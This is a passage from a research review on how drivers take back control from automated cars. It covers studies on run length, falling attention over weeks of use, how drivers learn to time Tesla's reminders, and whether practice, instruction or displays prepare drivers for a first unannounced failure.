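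Nobody crashed. The average takeover time was 2.91 seconds after the short run and 3.53 seconds after the long one, and the difference was 0.52 seconds in the researchers' statistical model. Much of the difference came from four drivers who had to try again after the long run because they didn't hold down the buttons that switched the automation off for the required 0.6 seconds. No driver made this mistake after the short run. Without those four drivers, the average after the long run was 3.12 seconds.

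Pipkorn and colleagues think these drivers had forgotten the procedure, or were so absorbed in the game that they clicked the buttons as they would for cruise control. Three of the four had the long run second, when more time had passed since they practised. All four mistakes followed the long run, but this is weak evidence that its length caused them. Even if length made no difference, there would be a 12.5 per cent chance (2 × 0.5⁴) that all four mistakes followed runs of the same length.

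Once they had control, drivers handled the cones well after both runs. They began to steer 3.4 seconds before reaching the cones when the automated run had been short, 3.2 seconds before when it had been long, and 3.0 seconds before in manual driving. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 1.3 to 1.6 m/s², far below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive manoeuvre. The drivers had already been through the cones at least twice, so the experiment shows that 14 minutes of automation did little harm to a practised manoeuvre, but not how drivers would respond to a surprise.

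Radlmayr's doctoral thesis, *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), helps to separate the effect of time spent in automated driving from the effect of experience with the automation. In the study, 39 people rode in a simulated automated car with nothing else to do and took over three times, once after 30 minutes and twice after 5, in varying order. They had seven seconds to deal with a crash site, a construction site or a motorway junction. Twenty had no other traffic around them, while the other 19 rode among 20 vehicles per kilometre and so saw the car change lanes more often.

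| Run before the takeover | Average takeover time, no traffic | Average takeover time, with traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First 5-minute run | 1.76 s | 2.00 s |
| Second 5-minute run | 1.95 s | 1.99 s |
| 30-minute run | 2.23 s | 1.93 s |

The length of the run had no significant effect on takeover time (p = 0.45) or on the smallest time to collision (p = 0.59). If seeing the car cope with traffic made drivers slower to take over, takeover times after 30 minutes should have risen most for the drivers in traffic, but theirs did not rise at all. This is a weak test, because routine lane changes may do little to convince drivers that the car can handle an emergency. Takeover times also varied by about a second between drivers, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a second.

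Drivers were slightly drowsier after 30 minutes, judging by the share of time their eyes were closed. They also shifted more in their seats, which Radlmayr thinks may have been a sign of discomfort. Neither change had a detectable effect on the takeover. Drivers were in much the same state in both five-minute runs, and Radlmayr suggests that taking over wakes people up for a while. That would fit Bourrelly's advice to break up long runs.

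Takeover times did not improve from the first takeover to the third either (p = 0.99). Everyone had practised a takeover beforehand, which may have removed most of the usual first-time delay. Practice and tiredness may also have cancelled each other out, since by the third takeover each driver had done two more takeovers but had spent 40 minutes in the automated car.

### Why the results disagree

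Pipkorn and colleagues compare their results with Bourrelly's and with two other simulator experiments. In 2017, Feldhütter and colleagues compared runs of 5 and 20 minutes and found almost no difference. Jarosch and Bengler compared runs of 25 and 50 minutes and found more collisions or loss of control after the longer run.

| Experiment | Runs compared | Warning before the hazard | Result after the longer run |
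|---|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues, test track | 4.5 and 14 min | 9–11 s | 0.5 s slower, no crashes |
| Feldhütter and colleagues, simulator | 5 and 20 min | 6 s | 0.1 s slower, driving no worse |
| Radlmayr, simulator | 5 and 30 min | 7 s | No significant difference |
| Jarosch and Bengler, simulator | 25 and 50 min | 7 s | More collisions or loss of control |
| Bourrelly and colleagues, simulator | 10 and 60 min | 10 s | 0.5 s slower, sharper swerves |

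The most obvious explanation is the length of the runs, since driving got worse only in the two experiments with runs of 50 minutes or more. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the amount of warning is a less likely explanation, because harmful effects appeared with 7 and 10 seconds' warning, while little or no effect appeared with 6 and 9 to 11 seconds. The difference between simulators and real cars can't be the main reason, because results varied even among the simulator experiments.

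However, takeovers do not seem to get steadily worse with every minute. If the 0.52-second delay on the test track came from the extra 9.5 minutes of automation, then at the same rate Bourrelly's extra 50 minutes should have added

0.52 ÷ 9.5 × 50 ≈ 2.7 seconds

The actual delay was about half a second. This supports the idea that the delay on the track had more to do with the buttons than with the length of the run.

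There is no clear threshold at 50 minutes either. In Ko-HAF, a German research project on automated driving, uninterrupted drives of up to 90 minutes had no clear and consistent effect on takeovers, according to Radlmayr's summary. Monotonous drives could make people measurably drowsier within 20 to 30 minutes, but individuals differed greatly. Some researchers therefore waited until each driver reached a set level of drowsiness before requesting a takeover. Their results were also inconsistent, with small effects on takeover quality at most.

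What drivers do during the run may explain some of the disagreement. People who read or watch videos are less likely to show signs of drowsiness than people who monitor the automation, according to a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues that Radlmayr cites. But Bourrelly's drivers became drowsier even though they had a film to watch. Tedious and demanding tasks may also be tiring. When Jarosch and others ran experiments with such tasks, drivers did not take over more slowly, but more of them braked to a full stop.

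Looking only at an average can also obscure the most dangerous outcome, a driver falling asleep. Radlmayr concludes that the usual warning of five to ten seconds is too short for a sleeping driver to wake up and take over safely. If a longer run leaves most drivers unaffected but puts one in fifty to sleep, the average takeover time may hardly change, even though the risk of a serious crash has increased.

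This matters more for partial automation, where drivers have to watch the road and can't watch a film to stay awake. None of the five experiments tested this under partial automation. The Volvo experiments with unprompted events all staged the obstacle after 30 minutes, so they can't show whether drivers would have done better after five minutes.

### When the automation has already failed

The five duration experiments varied how long the automation worked, but not how reliable it was. To test the effect of reliability, researchers would need to keep the drive the same length and let the automation make mistakes for only some drivers.

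In the Volvo experiments, drivers whose car had already drifted out of its lane hit the garbage bag about as often as drivers whose run had been flawless, but this comparison is rough because the groups were small and had different training.

At the other extreme, failures every few minutes seem to keep drivers alert, as in the simulator study by de Winter and colleagues, but drivers wouldn't accept a car that failed so often. It would be more useful to know whether one failure a week or a month has any effect, but these experiments are too short to show this.

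### Five days of commuting

For *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019) had 49 people make the same 30-minute simulated commute at the University of Nottingham on five consecutive days. The car offered conditional automation on a dual carriageway for about 20 minutes of each trip. Participants brought whatever they would want to use on such a journey, mostly phones, and looked at the road less as the week went on.

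On four of the days, the car gave drivers 60 seconds to prepare before handing back control near the end of the dual carriageway. On the fourth day, it ran into thick fog partway through the drive, and an urgent alarm sounded only ten seconds before drivers had to take over.

The researchers recorded how well people controlled the car in their first ten seconds of manual driving.

| Day | Handover | Average position of the car |
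|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine | More than 2 m left of the lane centre after 3 s, and still about 1.5 m off after 10 s |
| 2 | Routine | Crossed the lane line, and took about 8 s to return |
| 3 | Routine | Crossed the lane line, and took about 8 s to return |
| 4 | Emergency, in fog | Stayed in the lane, with the smallest deviation of the week |
| 5 | Routine | Stayed in the lane, about 0.5 to 0.8 m off centre |

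The first takeover was the worst, even though it was routine and came with a minute's notice. Twenty-six of the 49 drivers looked or sounded startled when they got control on day one, compared with six on day five. Some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator. Most drivers who drifted left then steered back towards their original position, which suggests that they had not meant to leave it, although they may have been thinking of changing lanes.

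Drivers controlled the car surprisingly well after the emergency. The researchers suspect the alarm made them more alert. But drivers had also practised on the three previous days, and their steadiness did not differ significantly between days four and five. Many also slowed down in the fog, which may have made steering easier. Even so, drivers held their lane less steadily after the emergency than in manual driving earlier the same day, and their speed varied more.

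The emergency shows that people who take over every day can cope with a more urgent request than usual, but not how they would have responded if the car had driven into the fog without an alarm or if they had never taken over before.

With routine practice, drivers also took longer to put their hands on the wheel. On day one, they had both hands on it an average of 16 seconds after the "prepare to drive" message. By day five, they took 20 seconds. More of them had their eyes on the road when they got control, 39 compared with 22 on day one, so they may have learned how much time they had. Taking longer is harmless when the car always gives a minute's notice, but it could be dangerous if the car sometimes gives much less.

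### Why trust survived the emergency

Drivers' trust in the car did not fall after the emergency. It averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale on day one and generally rose during the week. Large, Burnett and colleagues report in the abstract of *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that trust and acceptance of the technology were both highest on day five. The evidence is clearer for acceptance, which was significantly higher on day five than on any other day. Trust was significantly higher on days three, four and five than on day two, but the tests do not show that trust was higher on day five than on day one.

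An earlier Nottingham study suggests why an emergency might not damage trust. In *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving*, Large, Burnett and colleagues gave six people a similar week of commuting, with only five seconds' notice to take over in the fog on day four. The next day, with one driver absent, two trusted the car much less and saw the handover as a sign that it was not competent. The other three trusted it more and thought it was intelligent of the car to recognise its own limits.

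Average trust can therefore stay stable while individual drivers' trust changes in opposite directions. The three drivers who trusted the car more also had a reason to, because the car was supposed to request a takeover when it needed one, and it did. From their point of view the flawless run had not ended, and a dramatic but successful handover may even have strengthened their belief that the car would always warn them.

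The emergency had some lasting effect. Drivers in the larger study rated the day-five drive as demanding more attention than the drives on days one to three, but less than the emergency itself. They may have been a little warier the day after the emergency without trusting the car any less.

### Can minutes or days stand in for months?

Short experiments can represent tiredness reasonably well, because it mostly builds up within a trip rather than over months of ownership. If an hour of automation makes people drowsy in a simulator, it will probably do so on a real motorway too, although the sense of real danger may keep some drivers more alert.

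Experience is much harder to reproduce. The Nottingham drivers had less than two hours of automated driving. Someone who made the same trip on 220 working days would have more than 70 hours of it in a year. If the car stopped correctly for other traffic ten times on each trip, the driver would experience 50 correct stops in the first week and 2,200 in the first year. By Laplace's formula, the estimated chance of a failure at the next stop would fall from about 2 per cent after the first week to less than 0.05 per cent after the first year.

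Whether this would make the first takeover worse depends on how confidence affects attention. Drivers may stop preparing for a failure once it seems unlikely, and a 2 per cent chance may already seem unlikely enough. A week of use would then produce most of the effect. The fairly high trust on the first day in Nottingham gives this idea some support. But if drivers keep relaxing as failures seem rarer, even a week-long study would greatly underestimate the problem. Acceptance was still rising on day five, so at least one attitude had not settled.

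Drivers may also forget how to take over. Those who take over at the end of every motorway trip are unlikely to, but they could still forget what an emergency alert means if they have heard it only once. The four drivers on the test track who let go of the buttons too soon are weak evidence that such problems could begin within minutes.

Researchers could measure the effect of months of use directly by recruiting new owners of the same car and randomly choosing when to test each of them, such as after a week, three months or a year. Everyone would take the same short drive on a test track and then meet the same unprompted event, so tiredness could not explain a difference between the groups. Owners whose cars had already failed on the road should stay in the study but be analyzed separately, to show whether a real failure makes drivers more careful and for how long.

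## How does drivers' attention to the road change over days and weeks of use?

Drivers tend to pay less attention to the road as they get used to automation, although some are distracted from the start. The change can appear within a few drives in a simulator and within a few weeks in a real car. Whether it makes drivers respond worse when the automation first fails is less clear. Most studies that followed drivers over time never staged an unprompted event. In one that did, two groups spent the same share of time looking away from the road but responded differently.

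### How researchers measure attention to the road

The simplest measure is the share of time that the driver's eyes are off the road. It can hide a dangerous change, because many short glances add up to the same share as a few long ones. Suppose two drivers each look away 20 per cent of the time, one in one-second glances and the other in four-second glances, and an obstacle appears three seconds ahead at a random moment. Each driver has a 20 per cent chance of looking away at that moment. The first driver will look up within a second and so always has at least two seconds left. The second has a 50 per cent chance of looking away for more than two seconds longer, so the chance of having less than one second left is

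0.20 × 0.50 = 10 per cent

Researchers therefore also report the length of single glances, especially the longest ones.

A third measure, percent road centre, is the share of gaze that falls within a small area around the road straight ahead. A low figure suggests distraction, but a very high one can also be a bad sign, because a driver who stares straight ahead is not checking the mirrors or the next lane. On the Swedish test track, a fixed stare was one of the habits associated with crashing.

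Drivers' minds may also wander. In *Trust rises, attention falls* (Chouchane, 2026), 55 people who had never used partial automation supervised it on a 15-minute motorway drive. Those who moved their eyes in a more structured way, for instance between the road and the mirrors, reported less mind-wandering. Trust rose during the drive, and people whose trust rose more reported more mind-wandering. These correlations come from a single short drive, but they suggest that drivers can stop paying attention without looking away, which eyes-off-road time would not capture.

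### Four weeks with a partially automated Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks, with partial automation they could use as they liked. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two weeks with the last two.

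The researchers used video to record, second by second, whether the driver was doing something that occupies the hands and often the eyes, such as holding a phone, eating or using the car's screen. They also noted when both hands were off the wheel. They did not track drivers' eyes, so their figures are only a rough guide to eyes-off-road time, since someone who is eating may still be watching the road.

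A 2021 analysis of ten drivers found that, with the automation on, they became more disengaged in the later weeks. Group A in the table is the same ten drivers, so only groups B and C can show whether the finding holds for other people. The figures come from a longer preprint, *Rinse and repeat* by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), and cover only motorway-type roads.

| Group | Hours with automation on, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time on these activities, automation on | Time on these activities, manual driving |
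|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7% → 18.8% | 12.1% → 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4% → 24.7% | 12.8% → 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8% → 33.7% | 15.2% → 18.7% |

One of the two new groups, group B, reproduced the 2021 finding. With the automation on, the odds that a driver in this group was busy with one of these activities were 4.4 times as high in the later weeks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). Group C did not reproduce the finding, because its drivers were already busy about a third of the time in the first two weeks. Even in group A, the overall increase was not quite statistically significant in the new analysis (odds ratio 3.3, interval 0.96 to 11.2).

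Drivers in group A took both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of the time in the later weeks, up from 0.5 per cent. Those in group B almost never let go of the wheel, and they used phones and the car's screen less than before. But the share of time they spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from 1.1 to 24.0 per cent.

Group B's result is based on very little driving. Its ten drivers used the automation for a total of about 36 minutes in the later weeks, so 24.7 per cent is only about nine minutes. One or two drivers eating breakfast on the way to work could account for it.

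Drivers in group C used the automation for an average of two hours each in the first two weeks, while those in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes over all four weeks. If attention falls with hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, group C may have gone through the same change in the first few days, too early for a two-week average to show it. In the published paper, Reagan and colleagues similarly suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well could speed up the change.

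However, group C also had newer software and a different introduction to the car. The researchers emphasised the automation's benefits to group C, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limitations. The trial cannot separate these influences.

Some of the change may come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car. In groups A and C, drivers also did more of these activities in the later weeks when driving manually, with odds 39 and 53 per cent higher. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* supports this explanation, because its drivers did more non-driving tasks as they became familiar with the system, but the increase was not specific to driving with automation. Familiarity with the car does not explain the change in group B, whose drivers became no more distracted when driving manually.

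### Learning the timing of Tesla's reminders

Drivers also adapt to the reminders meant to keep them attentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation as they used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, switched on.

At the time, Autopilot checked for attention through the steering wheel, not a camera, so drivers could pass the check without looking at the road. If it detected no turning force on the wheel, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, it usually began to beep. Eventually it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A 2024 preprint by Mueller and colleagues gives the number of reminders per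 1,000 miles with Autopilot on.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the weeks went by but let fewer of them escalate. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing non-driving tasks. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. They most often responded by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee.

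The 26 per cent increase probably understates how much drivers changed. Many of the early reminders went to people who were already touching the wheel, but too lightly for the sensor. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of reminders in week 1 but only 43 per cent in week 4. If those percentages hold for the silent reminders, the number that drivers triggered with both hands off the wheel rose from

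262 × 0.20 ≈ 52 to 331 × 0.57 ≈ 189 per 1,000 miles

which is more than a threefold increase.

The researchers analysed drivers' behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so the results do not show how much drivers looked away over a whole trip. They also had no usable glance data for about a third of the silent reminders. The drivers also differed widely. Four of the 14 accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. According to IIHS's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, many drivers mastered the timing of the reminders, but only some used this skill to carry on with distracting activities.

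Drivers became quicker to respond to the reminders, with the average silent reminder lasting 3.5 seconds in week 1 and 3.1 seconds in week 4. But responding to a familiar message with a practised nudge is very different from noticing a stationary lorry.

### Repeated drives in a simulator

In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) had 31 people use conditional automation in a simulator on six different days. Participants could bring anything they wanted to read, eat or watch. The researchers compared the half-hour drives in sessions one, two, four and six, and left out two longer, deliberately monotonous drives.

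Drivers spent 32 per cent of the automated time on tasks that occupied their hands in the first session and 63 per cent in the sixth. The share of their gaze directed at the road centre fell from 30 to 20 per cent by the fourth session and was still 20 per cent in the sixth. Everyone had the same first drive, so part of the initial change could be due to that route. But the order of the later drives varied, and attention to the road kept falling between the second and fourth sessions.

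These drivers were allowed to look away, so they were not misusing the car. The levelling off after four sessions suggests that people adapt quickly to such a system, but six sessions are too few to show whether their attention would fall further over months.

The experiment was part of L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving. The project's report, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, covers three studies of repeated use: one in a simulator, one in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle and one in road tests of prototype cars. In it, Metz, Wörle and colleagues conclude that drivers get used to the automation, come to trust it and rate it positively. The simulator study appears to be the one with 31 drivers, so it does not count as separate evidence. Large and colleagues saw a similar rise in trust in the Nottingham commuting study.

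Partial automation is a harder test because drivers have to keep watching the road. At the Technical University of Munich, 45 people supervised a hands-free, partially automated car on five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, with a day or two between drives. The car tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30. For 22 of the drivers, the car drove faultlessly until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times on every drive and issued a takeover request four seconds before each one.

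Both groups looked away about 20 per cent of the time, and this did not change significantly over the five drives. In the group with the faultless car, single glances seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive, but the researchers did not test this statistically. The warnings may have limited the total time looking away while still allowing longer glances of up to five seconds. Glances became shorter again on the fifth drive, perhaps because participants knew it was the last session and expected something to happen.

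### Does looking away more lead to a worse response?

The two field trials cannot show whether drivers respond worse to hazards after weeks of use, because neither measured those responses. Reagan and colleagues worry that their drivers would be less ready for a hazard, but they base this on other research. They cite evidence that activities needing the eyes and hands raise crash risk in manual driving, and a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers took up such activities under partial automation and then did not recover from an unexpected failure. This is good reason to expect a poor response from someone who is looking away when the car fails, but it does not show that drivers respond worse in their fourth week than in their first.

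In the six-session motorway experiment, Metz and colleagues measured attention and takeovers in the same drivers. Percent road centre fell by a third, but takeovers did not get steadily worse. In every session, drivers on average looked at the road within a second of the request and switched the automation off after three to four seconds. They were slower in the second session but not in later ones. Experts who rated videos of the takeovers found no significant change in quality and considered only one takeover critical, in the first session.

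But drivers in that experiment always had 15 seconds' notice, and most rated the situations as harmless or merely unpleasant. The results show that people can pay less attention to the road and still respond well to an early request, but not that they would notice a hazard by themselves.

The Munich experiment comes closer to a direct test, because every driver came to a construction barrier blocking the lane near the end of the fifth drive. A 10 km/h sign stood about 50 metres before the barrier. The car did not slow down or give an alert for either. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

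| | Faultless car until then | Car with five takeover requests per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers whose car had been faultless responded significantly later (p = 0.039), but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of time they had spent looking away during the five drives (p = 0.66), so total eyes-off-road time is unlikely to explain the difference. The drivers who had received takeover requests trusted the car less, looked at the instrument display more, and had already taken over at least 20 times. Any of these could have helped them respond sooner. The researchers also tested the two groups several months apart instead of assigning people to them at random, so the drivers may have differed in other ways.

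The experiment also cannot show that five drives made anyone worse at responding, because nobody met the barrier on the first drive. Researchers could test this by staging the failure on the first drive for half of the participants and on the fifth for the rest. In the second group, they could also check whether the people whose glances had lengthened most were the slowest to respond.

Chouchane also measured gaze and takeover time in the same people, but the main associations were among trust, gaze and mind-wandering and did not involve takeover time.

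### Do drivers look away when the risk is low?

Drivers may look away more because they have learned when they can do so safely. Metz and colleagues interpret their results through risk homeostasis, a theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a level they accept. If automation makes a drive feel safer, drivers may respond by giving some of their attention to something else. In the motorway experiment, the share of drivers' gaze on the road was about five percentage points higher when the car was overtaking than when it stayed in its lane. This difference persisted as their overall attention to the road fell, so they were still adjusting to the situation in the last session.

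Other evidence fits this view. Reagan and colleagues describe a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers' mental workload with partial automation on was lower after six weeks of use, but only on an undemanding stretch of motorway. In the Volvo trial, groups A and B at first did fewer non-driving tasks with the automation on than in manual driving, perhaps to see how the car performed before relying on it. Such tasks may also be less dangerous when the car is keeping its lane and distance. Reagan and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody has shown whether the benefit outweighs the extra distraction.

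Adapting in this way works only if drivers can tell when the risk is high. They can see that the car is overtaking or that traffic is getting heavier, but not that a sensor is about to fail or, as on the Swedish track, that the vehicle in front is hiding an obstacle.

Drivers who time their glances by the car's reminders also depend on the car to detect hazards. If it has not detected one, nothing triggers an earlier reminder.

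## Can practice, instruction or design prepare drivers for the first failure?

Practising takeover requests helps drivers handle their first real one better, but there is little evidence that it prepares them for a failure that comes without a request. Telling drivers about the car's limits seems to change how they supervise it more than how they respond. Some designs keep drivers more involved, but researchers have mostly tested these designs for a few minutes on people who had reason to expect trouble.

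### Practising takeover requests

A driver who has already heard the alert and switched off the automation once does not have to work out how to switch it off in an emergency. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Hergeth and colleagues gave drivers either no preparation, a description of takeover requests, experience of one, or both the description and the experience. All the drivers then faced two takeover situations.

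Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second, most likely because the first situation had also given the unprepared drivers some practice, so they had caught up. Rehearsing in a car park before using the car on the road could therefore let drivers make their clumsiest takeover where it does no harm.

The unprepared drivers also trusted the automation most, both before and after using it, which suggests that preparation may make people a little warier as well as more skilled. But the automation requested every takeover in this experiment, so the results don't show whether wariness would help drivers notice a failure that came without a warning.

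Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, also conclude that practice matters, but on weaker evidence. They had 134 people use simulated conditional automation on three drives, each ending in a situation that might require a takeover. The minimum time to collision rose by an estimated 0.76 seconds per drive, and drivers steered and braked less sharply.

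However, all drivers met the same situations in the same order, and only the one on the second drive required a takeover. The statistical model adjusts for that, so the remaining comparison is between the first drive, where the car passed very close to a slower vehicle, and the third, where it braked late for one. The third situation was less critical, so drivers may have had more room to spare even if they had learned nothing. Their takeover times did not improve significantly.

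### Does practice carry over to a different failure?

Practising with takeover requests teaches drivers what to do when an alert sounds, but it may not help them notice a failure that triggers no alert. In *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA describes an experiment on this that it ran with Dresden University of Technology. Forty-nine people rode in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle on a test track for 40 minutes while reading, answering emails or doing something else of their choice. After several uneventful laps, some got a takeover request for no apparent reason, and others got one with a message about a sensor malfunction. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without an alert.

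No driver took over safely and in time. Six regained control when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 acted too late or not at all. After clear takeover requests, they had taken an average of 5.1 seconds to be ready with their hands on the wheel.

The earlier alert did change where drivers looked. After the false alarm, they spent about 44 per cent of their time watching the traffic and the car's controls and displays, up from 35 per cent, and the justified request had a similar effect. This was not enough for them to catch a slow drift, though they were allowed to look away. Every driver had received some kind of alert, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without one.

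Drivers who have to watch the road may benefit more from practice. In the Munich experiment on city driving, people who had already taken over at least 20 times on request responded sooner to an unannounced barrier than people whose car had been faultless. But on the Volvo track, drivers who had experienced a lane drift 15 minutes earlier hit the garbage bag about as often as other drivers.

Experience seems to carry over best when the failures are similar and close together. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 13 students supervised a simulated car with their hands off the wheel while doing a number task on a laptop. After about a minute, the car drove towards a fallen tree that it had not detected, and a minute later towards a stalled motorcycle. Ten students did nothing about the tree, but only two did nothing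 about the motorcycle, even though the students had about two seconds to respond instead of five.

This first-failure effect is large and comes from comparing the same drivers at both obstacles. However, the obstacles came only a minute apart, and Cabrall and colleagues don't expect drivers to learn this way on real roads, where hazards are rarer. Some students may also have been unsure at first what they were allowed to do.

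Another 13 students kept a hand on the wheel. Two of them failed to respond to the tree and two to the motorcycle, so there was no first-failure effect in this group. That seems to conflict with the Volvo results, where holding the wheel did not help drivers avoid an obstacle. One possible reason is that the researchers in the student study identified responses from changes in steering or braking, and a hand resting on the wheel may have moved it slightly and been counted as a response.

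### Telling drivers what to expect

In 2018, Körber and colleagues used different introductions to raise or lower drivers' trust in a simulated automated car. According to Souders and colleagues, drivers whose introduction raised their trust watched the road less, and when they had to take over, they did so in riskier ways and were more likely to crash.

Practice could explain much of the difference in crashes between the two groups, because their introductions included a practice drive as well as a video and text. The high-trust group practised taking over on an empty road, whereas the low-trust group practised in a critical situation that resembled the final test. The difference therefore does not establish that a cautious introduction prevents crashes.

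Souders and colleagues therefore gave all their participants the same practice. Everyone watched a video about the levels of automation and the limits of the simulated car, which ended for half of them with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, and for the rest with a list of benefits that more advanced automation might bring. The ending made no significant difference to how much people watched the road or how well they took over, and takeover times differed by an estimated 0.13 seconds. This makes practice a more plausible explanation for Körber's result, but the two videos were nearly identical, so a stronger message might still have an effect.

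The best test with a real partially automated car comes from Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They modified an Infiniti at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute so that its steering could be more or less capable, and trained 96 drivers to expect one or the other, so only some of them had accurate expectations. The drivers used the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. Halfway through the track session, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

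On public roads, drivers trained to expect a capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether or not the system was capable, and this was still true just before the surprise event. Neither the training nor the car's actual capability had a detectable effect on how quickly drivers responded to the event. However, each combination of training, capability and event had only about 12 drivers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

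Several drivers, across every combination of training and capability, saw the slow vehicle and did not brake. They said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The car's adaptive cruise control could probably handle that vehicle, so waiting was less risky than on the Volvo track.

### Why knowing about a limit may not be enough

Sixteen of the 60 Volvo drivers who had attended a class crashed, even though the class covered the situation they faced. Information about a system's limits is usually general, but a driver has to decide about one particular object.

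A driver who believes that her car misses one stationary object in ten should still be 90 per cent confident that it will brake for an object in her lane. Waiting a moment to find out seems reasonable, because if the car brakes, waiting does no harm and saves her a needless swerve. But by the time she knows that the car won't brake, she may have only a second left.

Her experience also gives her reason to doubt the warning. She may have heard about the limit once, a week ago, and have since watched the car slow down correctly dozens of times. Even drivers who are certain about a limit may act late, as Lee's participants did in the simulated town.

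Written information may have less effect than a class. Souders and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which printed information about the car did not help people recognise when they needed to take over. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, a study of manuals and videos, people learned roughly what the systems were for but were less sure about the alerts and when to use each system.

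Most people neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*. Cars could provide instruction themselves. In a 107-mile road study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) gave some drivers a video to watch while parked and others short interactive messages at set points along the route. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) acknowledges that little is known about what makes training effective.

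Drivers might benefit from a rule tied to something they can see, such as getting ready to brake whenever the vehicle in front changes lane. A driver following this rule would not have to judge whether the car had detected an obstacle. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

### Showing drivers what the car detects

Attention reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes, and Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore them. Lu (2019) tested a more specific alert, a "monitoring request" that asks drivers to look up because they may soon need to take over. It concluded that using monitoring requests with takeover requests could be safer than using takeover requests alone. But when no takeover request followed the monitoring request, drivers responded later, and some didn't respond at all. They seem to have relied on a second alert.

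Displays could instead show drivers what the car has and hasn't detected. Wang and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated car and tested several versions of a head-up display. One drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew a line along the path it planned to take over the next three to five seconds, and a third showed both. A comparison group saw neither the boxes nor the line. During a silent failure, the hazard had no box around it or the planned path ran through it.

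The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware, so showing the planned path may be less useful for a first failure if its main effect is to make people trust the car more. The weakness of the boxes is that a driver has to notice when one is missing. That may be easy when the display is new and failures are frequent, but harder after months in which every important object had a box.

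The experiment also had only about 12 drivers per display, half of them in simulated daylight and half at night. All were familiar with driver assistance systems.

Designers can also show drivers continuously how reliable the automation is. In Hopkins's simulator experiment, drivers had a reliability display, a takeover request six seconds before the failure, or neither. Both the display and the request improved takeovers. When there were clues on the road that a failure was coming, drivers with the display appeared to take over sooner and better than those with the request.

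A continuous display of the automation's reliability gives drivers time to prepare, and they can check it against what they see outside. But like a takeover request, it can't help with an object that the car fails to detect, and it may show high reliability until the collision.

### Involving the driver in lane changes

Drivers could also stay involved by doing some of the driving. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, tested this with 85 BMW employees in a simulator. Each completed three drives of about 12.5 minutes with conditional automation and could answer quiz questions on a screen.

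Every drive included four lane changes. On one drive, the car made them by itself. On another, the driver put both hands on the wheel and pressed the indicator, and the car changed lanes under the driver's supervision. On the third, the driver switched the automation off and changed lanes manually. The order of the drives was random. Near the end of each drive, the vehicle ahead braked hard for a crashed car, and drivers got a takeover request 4.7 seconds before they would have collided.

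| Average result | Automated lane changes | Supervised lane changes | Manual lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of braking after the request | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Hardest braking after the request | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
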